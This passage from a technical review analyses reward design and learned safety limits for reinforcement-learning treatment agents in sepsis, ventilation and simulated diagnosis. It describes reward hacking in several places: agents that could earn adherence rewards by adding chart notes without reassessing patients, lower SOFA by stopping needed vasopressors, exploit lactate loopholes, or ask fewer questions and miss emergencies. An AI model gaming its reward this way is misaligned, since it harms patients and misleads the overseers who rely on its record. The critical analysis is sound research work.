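The 2021 edition recommended a pressure of 65 mmHg *or higher*. An agent trained on that wording would receive no penalty at 90 mmHg, but the 2026 wording discourages using vasopressors to raise the pressure that high. The panel also used to recommend norepinephrine over all other vasopressors, but now only suggests it over vasopressin and angiotensin II (Guideline Central, 2026). According to CHEST Physician, the new edition carries forward 44 recommendations and adds 46 statements on new questions.

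Developers have to retrain the agent when a rule in its reward changes. They can edit a rule in a separate filter without retraining, but the agent will still follow the old rule, so the filter may have to correct it often.

Old records make the update harder. MIMIC-IV covers admissions from 2008 to 2019, before the panel suggested a target of 60–65 mmHg for older patients. Clinicians then probably aimed higher, as the usual-care doctors in the 65 trial did. A method that keeps the agent close to the records could therefore discourage treating to the lower target in the new guideline.

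### Rewarding adherence or outcomes

An agent can receive a reward at each step for following the guideline, long before anyone knows whether the patient will survive. Some evidence suggests that following guidelines helps. Prescott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 50 observational studies in which hospital programmes to improve sepsis care increased recommended treatment and reduced the odds of death by about a third. But in a randomised trial of 872 patients, a set of first-hour treatments brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes while its effect on deaths remained unclear, with a plausible range from roughly halving the risk to increasing it by 39%. A reward for prompt antibiotics would be higher with these treatments whether or not they reduced deaths.

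Rewarding adherence to the guideline can also reward documentation rather than care. The panel asks clinicians to reassess patients often during fluid treatment, but a program can detect this only from chart entries. An agent that can write notes could earn the reward by adding entries, even if no one reassessed the patient. Similarly, if the three-hour fluid window starts when someone records hypoperfusion, late recognition makes slow treatment look prompt.

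If the rule is wrong, rewarding adherence teaches the agent to repeat the error. An agent trained to reach 30 mL/kg will pass a test of adherence even if 20 mL/kg would have saved more lives. An outcome reward can in principle reveal the error, but its signal is late, sparse and confounded, as described earlier.

Many developers combine the two. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives a sepsis agent +15 for survival, −15 for death and −10 for violating the guideline, plus smaller rewards at each step. Ignoring those smaller rewards, if a patient has a two-in-three chance of survival when the agent follows the guideline, the expected reward is 5. Breaking the guideline would earn the same only if it made survival certain (15 − 10 = 5). For patients with better odds, breaking the guideline always earns less, so the penalty acts as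 an absolute ban, even where the guideline's advice is only conditional.

The same design also limits the total loss to 20 points. A death and one violation already add up to 25, so further violations don't increase the loss if the patient dies.

### SOFA and lactate as stand-ins for survival

The SOFA score rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings. In its original form, a patient on more than 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine gets 4 points for circulation. A patient on no vasopressor gets at most 1 point, however low the blood pressure. An agent rewarded for lowering the score can therefore reduce it by 3 points by stopping the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure then collapses. Other organs may fail later and raise the score again, but the agent still gets an immediate reward for the wrong action.

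The score also changes in jumps. If a patient's platelet count falls from 149 to 101 thousand per microlitre, the score stays the same, but a further fall to 99 adds a point. *TECM* replaces the steps with smooth curves so that the reward reflects small changes. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also smooths the score and adds a penalty for vasopressor use. That penalty may discourage overtreatment, but it also increases the reward for stopping a drug the patient needs.

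Lactate can rise for reasons other than poor circulation. Epinephrine, for example, can raise it directly, so rewarding an agent for lowering lactate may discourage it from using the drug, even though the panel suggests adding epinephrine when norepinephrine and vasopressin aren't enough. The agent may also keep giving fluid after it has stopped helping. SCCM advises clinicians to tailor fluid to the patient after the first dose rather than continue until lactate is normal.

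Some reward formulas create loopholes of their own. The 2026 reward with the 10-point guideline penalty has the same lactate loophole as the older sepsis agent discussed earlier, so a sharp rise followed by a slow fall earns points. With this reward's weight of 2, the example given for that agent would earn about 4 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival. The SOFA part has a smaller flaw, which is that instability scores slightly better than stability. Two steps at an unchanged score lose 0.05 points, while a rise of one point followed by a fall of one point loses nothing. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same formula with weights that clinicians set, but it still has the lactate loophole because the weights don't cause it.

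Patients with lactate above 2 mmol/L already have a higher risk of death, according to Prescott and colleagues. Yet *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* sets its safety limit at 8.5, so a patient at 8 counts as safe. The paper justifies this limit with evidence that risk rises steadily with lactate, but a steady rise doesn't support one cut-off over another.

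A link between a measurement and death also doesn't show that changing the measurement will save lives. Persistent low blood pressure is associated with worse outcomes, but aiming for 80–85 mmHg instead of 65–70 did not reduce deaths. The same could be true of SOFA and lactate. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) at least uses SOFA for the reward and lactate as a separate measure of safety in its simulator, so a policy cannot offset a dangerous lactate level with a better SOFA score.

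### Comparing reward designs on the same patients

Two 2026 studies trained agents with different rewards while keeping the patients and the learning algorithm the same. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, used records from 7,501 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, along with separate groups of patients on ventilators and kidney replacement therapy. Their own method, medR, has a language model write a reward function that favours improving health, recent measurements and less treatment. These are the off-policy estimates for sepsis:

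| Reward used in training | Estimated total reward |
|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own treatment) | −54.5 |
| Survival only | −45.3 |
| SOFA only | −13.1 |
| Survival and intermediate measures | −17.7 |
| medR | −12.4 |

Xu and colleagues report a 77.3% improvement over clinicians with medR. But the SOFA reward alone gives 76% by the same calculation, and its uncertainty range overlaps with medR's. To compare policies trained on different rewards, the team scored them all with another reward, generated by the language model DeepSeek-R1. The scores therefore measure how well each policy met one language model's criteria for good treatment, and a policy trained only on survival could score badly while saving as many patients as the others.

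Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and scored the course of illness from 1 to 5. The team then trained a network to give higher total rewards to patients with better scores. They calculated how closely several rewards tracked what happened to patients, on a scale from −1 to 1:

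| Reward | Days free of organ support | Death in hospital | Vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 |
| Survival, SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| Survival and vital signs | 0.22 | −0.48 | −0.17 |

Adding SOFA and lactate to the survival reward made it track recovery less closely. The strong correlations with death are less informative than they look, because every reward either includes survival or comes from a summary that usually reveals whether the patient survived. The survival-only reward should have matched death perfectly but did not, so the study may have defined death differently in the reward and in the correlation.

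Tan and colleagues then checked whether patients did better when their actual treatment was closer to each policy. The policy trained on discharge summaries did about as well as the others on deaths and better on recovery, and a Dutch database showed the same pattern. But the recovery measure, "days free of organ support", includes days without vasopressors. Patients who needed little of the drug have more such days by definition, and their treatment is closest to any policy that favours low doses. This could explain the better recovery result. The team compared the policies with a random one, but a policy that always recommends no drugs would have been a harder test of this explanation.

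SOFA did well in *medR*, where the measure favored better physiology, but poorly when judged by organ-support-free days. Each team's design performed best on that team's own measures, and Mengling Feng of the National University of Singapore was on both teams. The results show that the choice of reward changes the policy, but not which reward is best for patients.

### Rewards and limits that language models write

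Xu and colleagues also asked language models to write reward code in a single attempt. Policies trained with reward code from GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max scored −28.7 and −15.2 for sepsis, both worse than the policy trained with the simple SOFA reward. When a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, assigned credit to individual treatment steps after seeing whether the patient survived, the policy scored −17.9. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

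In medR, the language model first picks the important variables from a statistical summary of the data and explains each choice. The team repeats this several times, keeps the variables the model chose most consistently, and asks clinicians to check those variables and their explanations. The model then writes many candidate reward functions, and an algorithm selects one using numerical scores.

Checking a reward's variables does not show how they add up over a whole stay. medR rewards changes in a health score and subtracts a penalty for treatment. Over a whole stay, the changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, as in potential-based shaping. medR also reduces the weight of the health score over time, which Xu and colleagues say pushes the agent to stabilise patients early. But if that weight is close to zero by the end of a long stay, the patient's final health barely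 affects the total. The treatment penalty is then almost the only part the agent can still change, so the policy that treats least gets the highest total.

Tan and colleagues asked three clinicians to score 150 discharge summaries independently. The model's agreement with the clinicians was 0.910, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the model scored the summaries much as doctors would. It doesn't show that the treatment caused the outcome, or that the scoring scale reflects what patients want. The lowest score, 1, is for death after a rapid decline that might have been preventable, while death after a long and largely irreversible illness scores 2. The reward is therefore higher for a prolonged death than for a quick one, and some patients would strongly disagree with that ranking.

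Language models have also written safety limits. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* compared such limits with hand-written ones and with limits learned from treatment records. It reports that the learned limits performed best, judged by how many patients survived among those whose actual doses were closest to the policy's. That measure can favour a policy just because its doses resemble those given to healthier patients.

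A language model can also act as the judge during training. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) used one to score cancer treatment plans, and the reward collapsed late in one training run. Clinicians planned treatment for 6 to 10 cases each, and the study compared their rewards with the models'. Because the same judge scored both, the comparison cannot show whether the judge's standard is right.

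### The case for machine-readable guidelines

A guideline panel could publish its recommendations in a form that software can read, with exact thresholds, time windows, exceptions and version numbers. Developers would no longer have to translate the recommendations themselves, and clinicians could review one shared file instead of the code behind every system. When the panel revised a recommendation, developers could find the penalties that depended on it and retest them.

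Different kinds of statement would need different treatment. One reasonable scheme, with examples from the 2026 guideline, is:

| Statement | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong advice against a treatment | Starch-based fluids | Action mask |
| Strong advice on a target | Blood pressure of 65 mmHg | Cost with a budget |
| Conditional advice | At least 30 mL/kg of fluid | Small penalty, or a reminder to the clinician |
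| Either of two options | Generous or restricted fluid after the first 30 mL/kg | No penalty for either |
| Insufficient evidence | Methylene blue for shock that resists treatment | No reward; the clinician decides |

A shared file would make translations consistent, but it would not supply missing evidence or record a patient's wishes. It could also make arbitrary numbers look official. For example, the pressure recommendation does not define when the "initial" period ends, and no trial supports entering 24 hours. The panel could deliberately leave such fields blank, and each developer would then have to state and defend their own value.

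## Inferring safety limits from clinicians' decisions and preferences

Clinicians follow many limits that no guideline spells out, such as how fast to increase a drip rate in a frail patient. Developers can try to infer these limits from what clinicians do or prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain clinicians' decisions. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) starts with a known reward and infers limits from what clinicians avoided while pursuing it. In preference learning, people compare treatments, and developers fit a reward that reproduces their rankings.

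| | Data it needs | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded decisions, and a list of things clinicians might care about | The reward |
| ICRL | Recorded decisions, a reward, and examples of treatment that ignores the limits | The cost |
| Preference learning | Pairs of treatments or patient histories, with a judgement of which is better | A reward that ranks them the same way |

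### Inferring the goal

In a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the best policy for that reward treats patients much as the clinicians did. In 2019, Yu and Liu applied inverse reinforcement learning to ventilator weaning and sedation. They concluded that clinicians cared more about physiological stability, such as a steady heart rate and breathing rate, than about oxygenation.

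The same records are also consistent with another explanation. Two of the three oxygenation measures, the oxygen fraction and the pressure left in the lungs after each breath, are ventilator settings that clinicians choose. The third, oxygen saturation, may vary little because clinicians correct it quickly. An algorithm can then give saturation a low weight even though clinicians are watching it.

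Clinicians' decisions are always consistent with more than one reward. If every outcome earned zero, all treatments would be equally good and any choice would be optimal. Adding a potential-based term to a reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so we cannot tell from optimal decisions whether the clinicians' reward contains one.

### Inferring what clinicians avoid

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines ICRL as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow. If clinicians avoided a treatment that would have earned more reward, the algorithm infers that a constraint ruled it out.

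A standard version assumes that the probability of a course of treatment τ is

$$p(\tau)\propto e^{r(\tau)}\,\zeta(\tau)$$

where *r*(τ) is its total reward and ζ(τ), between 0 and 1, is how permissible it is. Suppose a low dose is worth 1 point and a high dose 2. With no limit, clinicians should give the high dose about 2.7 times as often. If they gave it 5 times and the low dose 95 times, the algorithm infers that the high dose is only about 2% as permissible as the low one.

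To fit ζ, the algorithm compares the expert records *D*<sub>e</sub> with treatment from a policy π that follows the current reward and limits:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(D_e)\propto \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D_e}[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau\sim\pi}[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau)]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the network that computes ζ. Each update makes the clinicians' treatment more permissible and the policy's treatment less so. The update's two terms cancel where the treatments are alike.

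In the example, a developer could also correct the reward instead of adding a constraint. If the high dose were worth −1.9 points, clinicians would give it 5 times in 100 without any limit. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches mathematically in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that correcting the reward takes less data, but the correction may not keep the policy safe in a new environment, whereas a separate constraint transfers better. This is a reason to keep the constraint separate from the reward when a hospital adopts a system trained elsewhere.

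### The Constraint Transformer

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* points out that earlier ICRL algorithms typically let a policy act freely in a live environment to find where it goes wrong. That is impossible with patients. Many of these algorithms also evaluate each state and action in isolation. Fang, Liu and Gong try to solve both problems with the Constraint Transformer, which they present in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*.

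The method uses treatment history because the same measurement or dose can be safe or dangerous depending on what came before. A mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg is worrying if it was 90 an hour ago but reassuring if it was 50. Raising a vasopressor dose to 0.8 µg/kg/min is a small step from 0.75 but a large, abrupt one from zero. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, reads the earlier measurements and treatments before it assigns a cost to the current step. Its attention is "causal" only in the sense that the cost of a step cannot depend on anything recorded later. Another layer weights the steps, so a critical hour can count for more than a whole day when the patient was stable.

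The records contain few labelled examples of treatment that breaks the limits, so a generative model produces them. It learns from the records how treatments, patient states and rewards follow one another, then generates artificial patient histories. The developers set very high target rewards and impose no limits, so the generated treatments tend to be more aggressive than those clinicians would choose. The training procedure uses these histories as violations, and the cost network learns to distinguish them from the clinicians' own using the formula above, with the generated histories in the second term.

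The costs learned in this step may not reflect safety, because the cost network is rewarded for any difference it finds between real and generated histories. If the generator's lactate values are smoother than real ones, for instance, the network may learn to assign a cost to smooth lactate. It may also learn to forbid a generated treatment that is better than what the clinicians did.

Policy training then uses the learned cost as a label on each recorded step. The policy is a constrained decision transformer (CDT), which learns to predict the next treatment from the patient's history and the reward and cost still to come. To use it, the developer specifies a high reward and a low cost, and the network outputs the treatment it predicts for that combination. This avoids having to adjust a penalty coefficient (a Lagrange multiplier) during training until the cost is low enough, but the network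 has to extrapolate if few recorded patients had both such a high reward and such a low cost.

### Zero unsafe doses with a ceiling of 0.11

In the sepsis experiment, the policy never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.75 µg/kg/min or a change of more than 0.75, while the DDPG agent described earlier did both. Both results follow from the new policy's low maximum dose, which was only 0.11. They don't by themselves show that the learned limits succeeded, because a policy that withheld vasopressors from every patient would achieve the same results.

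Some of the physicians' doses above 0.75 may have been mistakes, but others were presumably rescue treatment. A patient in refractory shock who needs 0.5 would get at most about a fifth of that. Fang and colleagues turned to learned limits partly because fixed ones made the agent withhold the drug, but the learned limits seem to have had much the same effect.

The other results fit this reading. Of the policies compared, the one with learned limits differed most from clinicians' vasopressor doses, which should not happen with a method meant to recover what clinicians consider safe. That policy also had the lowest doubly robust estimate, a form of off-policy evaluation that combines a predictive model with reweighted records. Neither result proves that the policy is harmful, since clinicians can be wrong and off-policy estimates are unreliable.

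The claim about survival is based on the measure described earlier, the share of survivors among patients whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's. Chance would give a score of 50%. The Constraint Transformer's policy scored 60.00%, higher than policies trained with hand-written limits or with limits from GPT-4, a 2023 language model. But a CDT trained without a cost function scored 58.90%, so the learned cost function added 1.1 of the 10 points above chance.

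No patient received the policy's recommendations, so even those 10 points do not mean that it would save anyone. With a ceiling of 0.11, its vasopressor doses best match those of patients who needed little or none of the drug, and these patients were less ill to begin with.

Fang and colleagues also tested the method on ventilator settings, where recorded treatment is limited as evidence in the same ways. They acknowledge that the method treats the experts' decisions as optimal. They also state that no other offline ICRL method existed for comparison, but *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* had introduced one earlier in 2024. That method infers limits from behaviour that would earn more reward than the experts' did, so it would have been a natural comparison.

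### Why a treatment may be missing from the records

A clinician may avoid a treatment because it is dangerous, because the pharmacy doesn't stock it, because it costs too much, or because nobody in the department was trained to use it. The record looks the same in each case. This is an identification problem, meaning that more records of the same kind will not show which reason applies.

ICRL can infer that a drug is prohibited when it was only unavailable. American regulators approved angiotensin II as a vasopressor in December 2017, but MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so the doctors in the dataset couldn't order it. If an algorithm included the drug among its options and the reward model predicted any benefit, ICRL would infer a strict prohibition, because clinicians never gave the drug even to patients for whom everything else was failing.

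A learned limit can just as easily permit an unsafe treatment, because it reflects how doctors practiced in a particular place and time, including their mistakes. For example, an algorithm trained on records from a period when doctors routinely gave starch-based fluids would learn that these fluids are permissible, although the current sepsis guideline strongly advises against them.

Clinicians sometimes avoid a treatment for a good reason that the database does not record. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid treatment, lists clinician judgement, earlier treatment and control of the source of infection among the factors its records may not capture. Suppose doctors withhold steroids from patients with an undrained abscess, who also tend to have high temperatures. If the database records the temperature but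 not the abscess, the algorithm may learn that steroids are unsafe in fever. It will then advise against them for feverish patients with no abscess and may recommend them for a patient with an undrained abscess and a normal temperature.

A support limit only marks where the records are thin, but a learned constraint also implies a reason for the gap, which can be wrong. The inference also depends on the reward estimates. If the agent overrates an untried dose, ICRL will infer a hidden rule to explain why clinicians didn't give it. The resulting limit might be useful because it blocks an overrated dose, but it would mislead anyone who took it as medical knowledge.

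Other data can sometimes help show whether clinicians avoid a treatment because it is dangerous or because it is unavailable or too expensive. If doctors start using a drug as soon as the hospital stocks it, their not using it earlier is weak evidence that it is dangerous. If hospitals with very different budgets all avoid it in the same patients, danger is a more likely reason. Developers can also ask clinicians why they would not give a treatment, which is slow but probably the best way to check a learned limit before using it.

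### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning goes further and makes people's judgements the training data. In the usual model, each option has a score *R*, and the probability that a clinician prefers A to B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If clinicians choose A over B in 80% of comparisons, the fitted scores differ by about 1.4. The predicted choices depend only on this difference, so adding 100 to both scores would not change them. The comparisons therefore rank A above B without showing whether either is safe.

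Asking clinicians to compare treatments can rule out some alternative explanations for their choices, which is an advantage over ICRL. A researcher can ask them to assume that every drug is in stock and free, or to compare doses that no patient has received. But the answers are then opinions about what would happen, and clinicians may share the same misconception. The comparisons also have to be fair. Tan and colleagues derived theirs from discharge summaries of different patients, so a better course could reflect a milder illness as well as better treatment. Comparing two treatment plans for the same patient would be fairer.

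Small errors in a learned reward or cost also add up over long tasks. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, warn of this problem in many existing methods, which learn a reward and a cost from human feedback, then train a policy on both. An error of 0.1 points per hour, always in the same direction, comes to 7.2 points over a three-day stay. Gong and colleagues instead train the policy directly on two kinds of feedback, comparisons of which behaviour is better and yes-or-no labels of whether it is safe. They work on continuous control tasks, not medicine, but the separate safety label would suit clinical use because an intensivist could prefer one plan to another and still consider both unacceptable.

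### VentPilot

The most recent clinical example is VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, which Lee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. According to Azra Bihorac's essay *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), it uses offline reinforcement learning and incorporates intensivists' preferences alongside recorded treatment. Bihorac's own group works on such methods.

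The study included 4,296 adults. The developers used data from 3,002 to build the system, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital for internal validation, and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States for external validation. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days are usually counted as the days, out of the first 28, when a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator.

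Five days is a large difference, and a difference in the same direction in another country makes a chance result less likely. But the comparison was observational. Clinicians chose every setting, and the researchers afterwards compared patients whose settings happened to be similar to VentPilot's advice with patients whose settings were not.

Suppose half of all patients are easy to manage and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half are difficult and average 8. Suppose also that clinicians' settings agree with the system for 80% of easy patients and 40% of difficult ones, and that following the system has no effect on anyone. Two-thirds of the high-agreement group are then easy patients, so the group averages 16 days. A quarter of the low-agreement group are easy patients, so that group averages 11. The 5-day difference is due entirely to the mix of patients in each group.

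Lee and colleagues weighted the comparison to adjust for differences between the groups. Weighting could remove the false benefit in this example if the records fully captured how difficult each patient's case was. As Bihorac points out, adjustment works only for measured differences, and a clinician may have chosen a setting because of a change the database barely recorded. The same bias could occur at both hospitals, so external validation does not rule it out.

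The study also estimated VentPilot's total reward with fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation, and the estimate was higher than the clinicians' reward. This reward is in the study's own units and is separate from ventilator-free days. If it reflects intensivists' preferences, a higher estimate may mean that the policy does more of what they prefer, which may or may not benefit patients.

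Other studies have reported similar associations. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* found worse outcomes the more clinicians' ventilation differed from the model's during recovery from anaesthesia. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which used reinforcement learning to choose herbal prescriptions, cautions that agreement with its policy may simply be a marker of patients who were better managed anyway.

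Measuring agreement can be useful for other purposes. In *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, a prospective study of another ventilator system, the main measure is the share of time that clinicians' settings fall within the recommended ranges. This can show how often the system would recommend a change, but not whether the clinician or the system is right when they disagree. A system that recommends wider ranges will also score higher without giving better advice.

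### When clinicians disagree

A learned reward usually hides disagreement. If six in ten clinicians prefer plan A, the model fits a score difference of about 0.4, and a policy that maximises the score chooses A every time. The result is the same whether all ten found the choice difficult or six were sure of A and four thought it dangerous. These situations are very different for safety, and developers need each clinician's answers and reasons to tell them apart.

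Methods that learn from records combine clinicians' judgments more crudely, because they give every decision equal weight. A doctor who works twice as many shifts has about twice the influence, and a large hospital has more influence than a small one. In the Singapore diabetes records, most decisions left treatment unchanged, so that choice would carry the most weight. A developer could give specialists' decisions more weight, but someone would have to decide who counts as a specialist.

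Rewards written by hand also depend on clinical judgment. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a weaning agent whose reward followed a protocol from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and included a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator. According to the same review, weaning too early and weaning too late are both associated with higher mortality, and the best time may be uncertain. Another hospital could reasonably choose a smaller penalty and get an agent that is more cautious about weaning.

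A majority vote seems the wrong way to set safety limits. If two of ten intensivists call a ventilator plan unsafe, it makes sense to find out why before the system recommends it. But if a single objection could block a treatment, the system might have nothing to offer the sickest patients, for whom every option is risky. Developers have to decide how many objections block a treatment, and they could require fewer when a safer alternative exists.

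Patients rarely take part in these comparisons. An intensivist can judge which of two plans is more likely to get someone off the ventilator sooner, but whether that is worth a higher chance of needing the breathing tube again is partly for the patient to decide. A reward learned only from doctors will reflect how doctors weigh that trade-off, even if the patient would weigh it differently.

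## Training language-model agents on clinical decisions

A dosing policy such as the AI Clinician receives the same set of measurements at every step and picks one of 25 doses. An agent built on a language model may start with a single line about an adult with chest pain and have to ask for the rest. At each turn it writes either a question or a final decision, so its state is the conversation so far. This creates new safety risks, because the agent may commit to a treatment before asking about the finding that would have ruled it out, or keep asking questions while the patient gets worse.

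Developers are interested in language models partly because they already contain a lot of clinical knowledge. Luo and Zhu (2025) point out in *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?* that ordinary reinforcement learning needs intensive engineering to build in such knowledge and keep patients safe, while a language model can take some of that knowledge from a prompt.

### Simulated patients and a reward that a program can check

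Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to score each answer by a fixed rule. It works well in mathematics, where the program can compare an answer with a known solution. Hospital records rarely allow this, because nobody knows how the patient would have done on another treatment. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, avoid the problem by inventing the patients. They trained MedGemma, a small medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on three simulated tasks:

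| Task | Decision | Findings to ask about | Final actions | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill triage | Whether to renew a blood pressure drug or painkiller | 12 | 5 | No, moderate or high risk |
| Diagnosis | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 | No, moderate or high risk |
| Titration | No, reduced or full anticoagulant treatment | 6 | 3 | Nine combinations of clot and bleeding risk |

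Each finding is either present or absent, and the simulator always answers truthfully. A utility matrix *U* assigns a score to every final action in every hidden state. The agent also loses 0.03 points per question, so its reward is

$$R = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\,n$$

where μ is the hidden state, *a* the final action and *n* the number of questions.

For one high-risk test patient with abdominal pain, an agent that asked four questions and then chose emergency treatment scored 0.83. Each question subtracts 0.03, so emergency treatment must have a utility of 0.95. Asking one question and admitting the patient scored only 0.17, which gives admission a utility of 0.20. By the same formula, an agent that asked one question and guessed "emergency" would score 0.92, more than the agent that asked four. Murphy and Saenz chose these utilities by hand, and clinical experts have not validated them.

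The researchers wrote the simulator, so they could also compute the best possible policy, which they call the oracle. For each available question, the oracle calculates how the possible answers would change the best action. It stops when no question would help enough to justify asking it. In the diagnosis task, it asks 3.9 questions on average.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most recent work of this kind trains the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from 2024 research on mathematical reasoning. GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate values. It compares several attempts at the same case:

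1. The model works through the case *G* times, with some randomness in what it writes. Murphy and Saenz used *G* = 8.
2. The program scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's advantage, *Â*. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.
4. Training makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely. It skips the simulated patient's replies, which the agent did not write.

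For each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote, training maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\bigr)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a fraction ε in one update. The last term penalises the policy for differing from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training.

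Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the abdominal case. In seven it admits the patient after one question, and in the eighth it asks four questions and chooses emergency treatment. The average reward is 0.25, so the careful eighth attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and the others −0.08, and training favours the careful attempt. But if the agent admits the patient in all eight, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about what it should have done. An agent that takes the careful route 2% of the time will do so at least once in only about 15% of groups of eight.

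Rare emergencies also add little to the average reward. Suppose three extra questions change the decision only for high-risk patients, whose utility then rises from 0.20 to 0.95. If the questions subtract 0.09 from the reward for every patient, asking everyone raises the average only when more than 12% of patients are at high risk. In the diagnosis test set, 2 in 60 were. In the real task, extra questions often help moderate-risk patients too, but an agent can still raise its average reward by asking fewer questions, even if it misses emergencies as a result.

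### Credit for reducing uncertainty

When the reward depends only on the outcome, GRPO gives every question in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not it was useful. Murphy and Saenz therefore tried adding credit for information. They measure uncertainty about the hidden state by its entropy *H*, which is zero when only one state is possible. The credit for a question is the drop in entropy after the answer:

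$$\Phi_t = H(\text{before}) - H(\text{after}),\qquad R_{\text{train}} = R + \lambda\sum_t \Phi_t$$

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the credit. If two states are equally likely and an answer makes one of them 90% likely, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 and the credit is 0.37. The researchers add the credit only in training and test every agent with the original reward. Unlike potential-based shaping, the credit can change the best policy, because it depends on how much uncertainty is left when the agent commits to a decision.

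The formula can penalize an agent for finding the first sign of an emergency. If a patient looks 90% likely to be fine and a worrying finding lowers that to 50%, uncertainty rises and the credit is −0.37. The agent loses points unless it goes on to establish whether the patient is in danger. Asking questions still earns credit on average across all patients, but GRPO compares attempts at the same case, and a high-risk patient's first answers may well lower the score.

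### Results in the diagnosis task

The figures for the first two training methods are averages over three training runs:

| | Overall value | High-risk value | High-risk support | Moderate-risk support | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only training | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| Information credit (λ = 0.2) | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
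| Asking and deciding trained separately | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 5.0 |

Value is the average test reward. Support is the share of cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward. It measures whether the agent can succeed on a case, even if it usually fails. For example, an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12.

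Outcome-only training raised the overall value by 0.034, but the value for high-risk patients fell by more than a third. About 60% of the overall gain came directly from asking fewer questions. Information credit raised the overall value further and returned the high-risk value to roughly its level before training.

However, only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the high-risk figures are anecdotal. The fall in support from 0.50 to 0.33 means that one of the three training runs failed on the one high-risk case that the untrained model could solve. The paper's text also gives the lower figure as 0.038, which is impossible with two cases and three runs. The results for the 35 moderate-risk patients are better evidence for information credit. Their support rose from 0.38 to 0.67, which is more than the variation between training runs.

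Even with the credit, the agent asked high-risk patients only 1.1 to 1.5 questions on average. The last method in the table tries to correct this by splitting each case into a first phase, in which the agent may only ask questions, and a second, in which it decides from what it has learned. The resulting agent asked more questions than the oracle and did no better on the high-risk cases, although an earlier checkpoint had done better.

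### How much credit to give

In the titration task, a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33. With λ = 0.03 the credit for it is 0.01, less than the 0.03 the question costs. With λ = 0.1 the credit just covers the cost, and with λ = 0.2 it is about double. The agent then profits from any informative question, whether or not the answer could affect treatment. The number of questions changed as this arithmetic predicts:

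| | Overall value | High-clot-risk value | Questions | Attempts with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −0.022 | 0.396 | 2.76 | 74% |
| λ = 0 (outcome only) | −0.012 | 0.627 | 1.40 | 91% |
| λ = 0.03 | −0.010 | 0.825 | 1.24 | 93% |
| λ = 0.1 | −0.036 | 0.556 | 2.67 | 62% |
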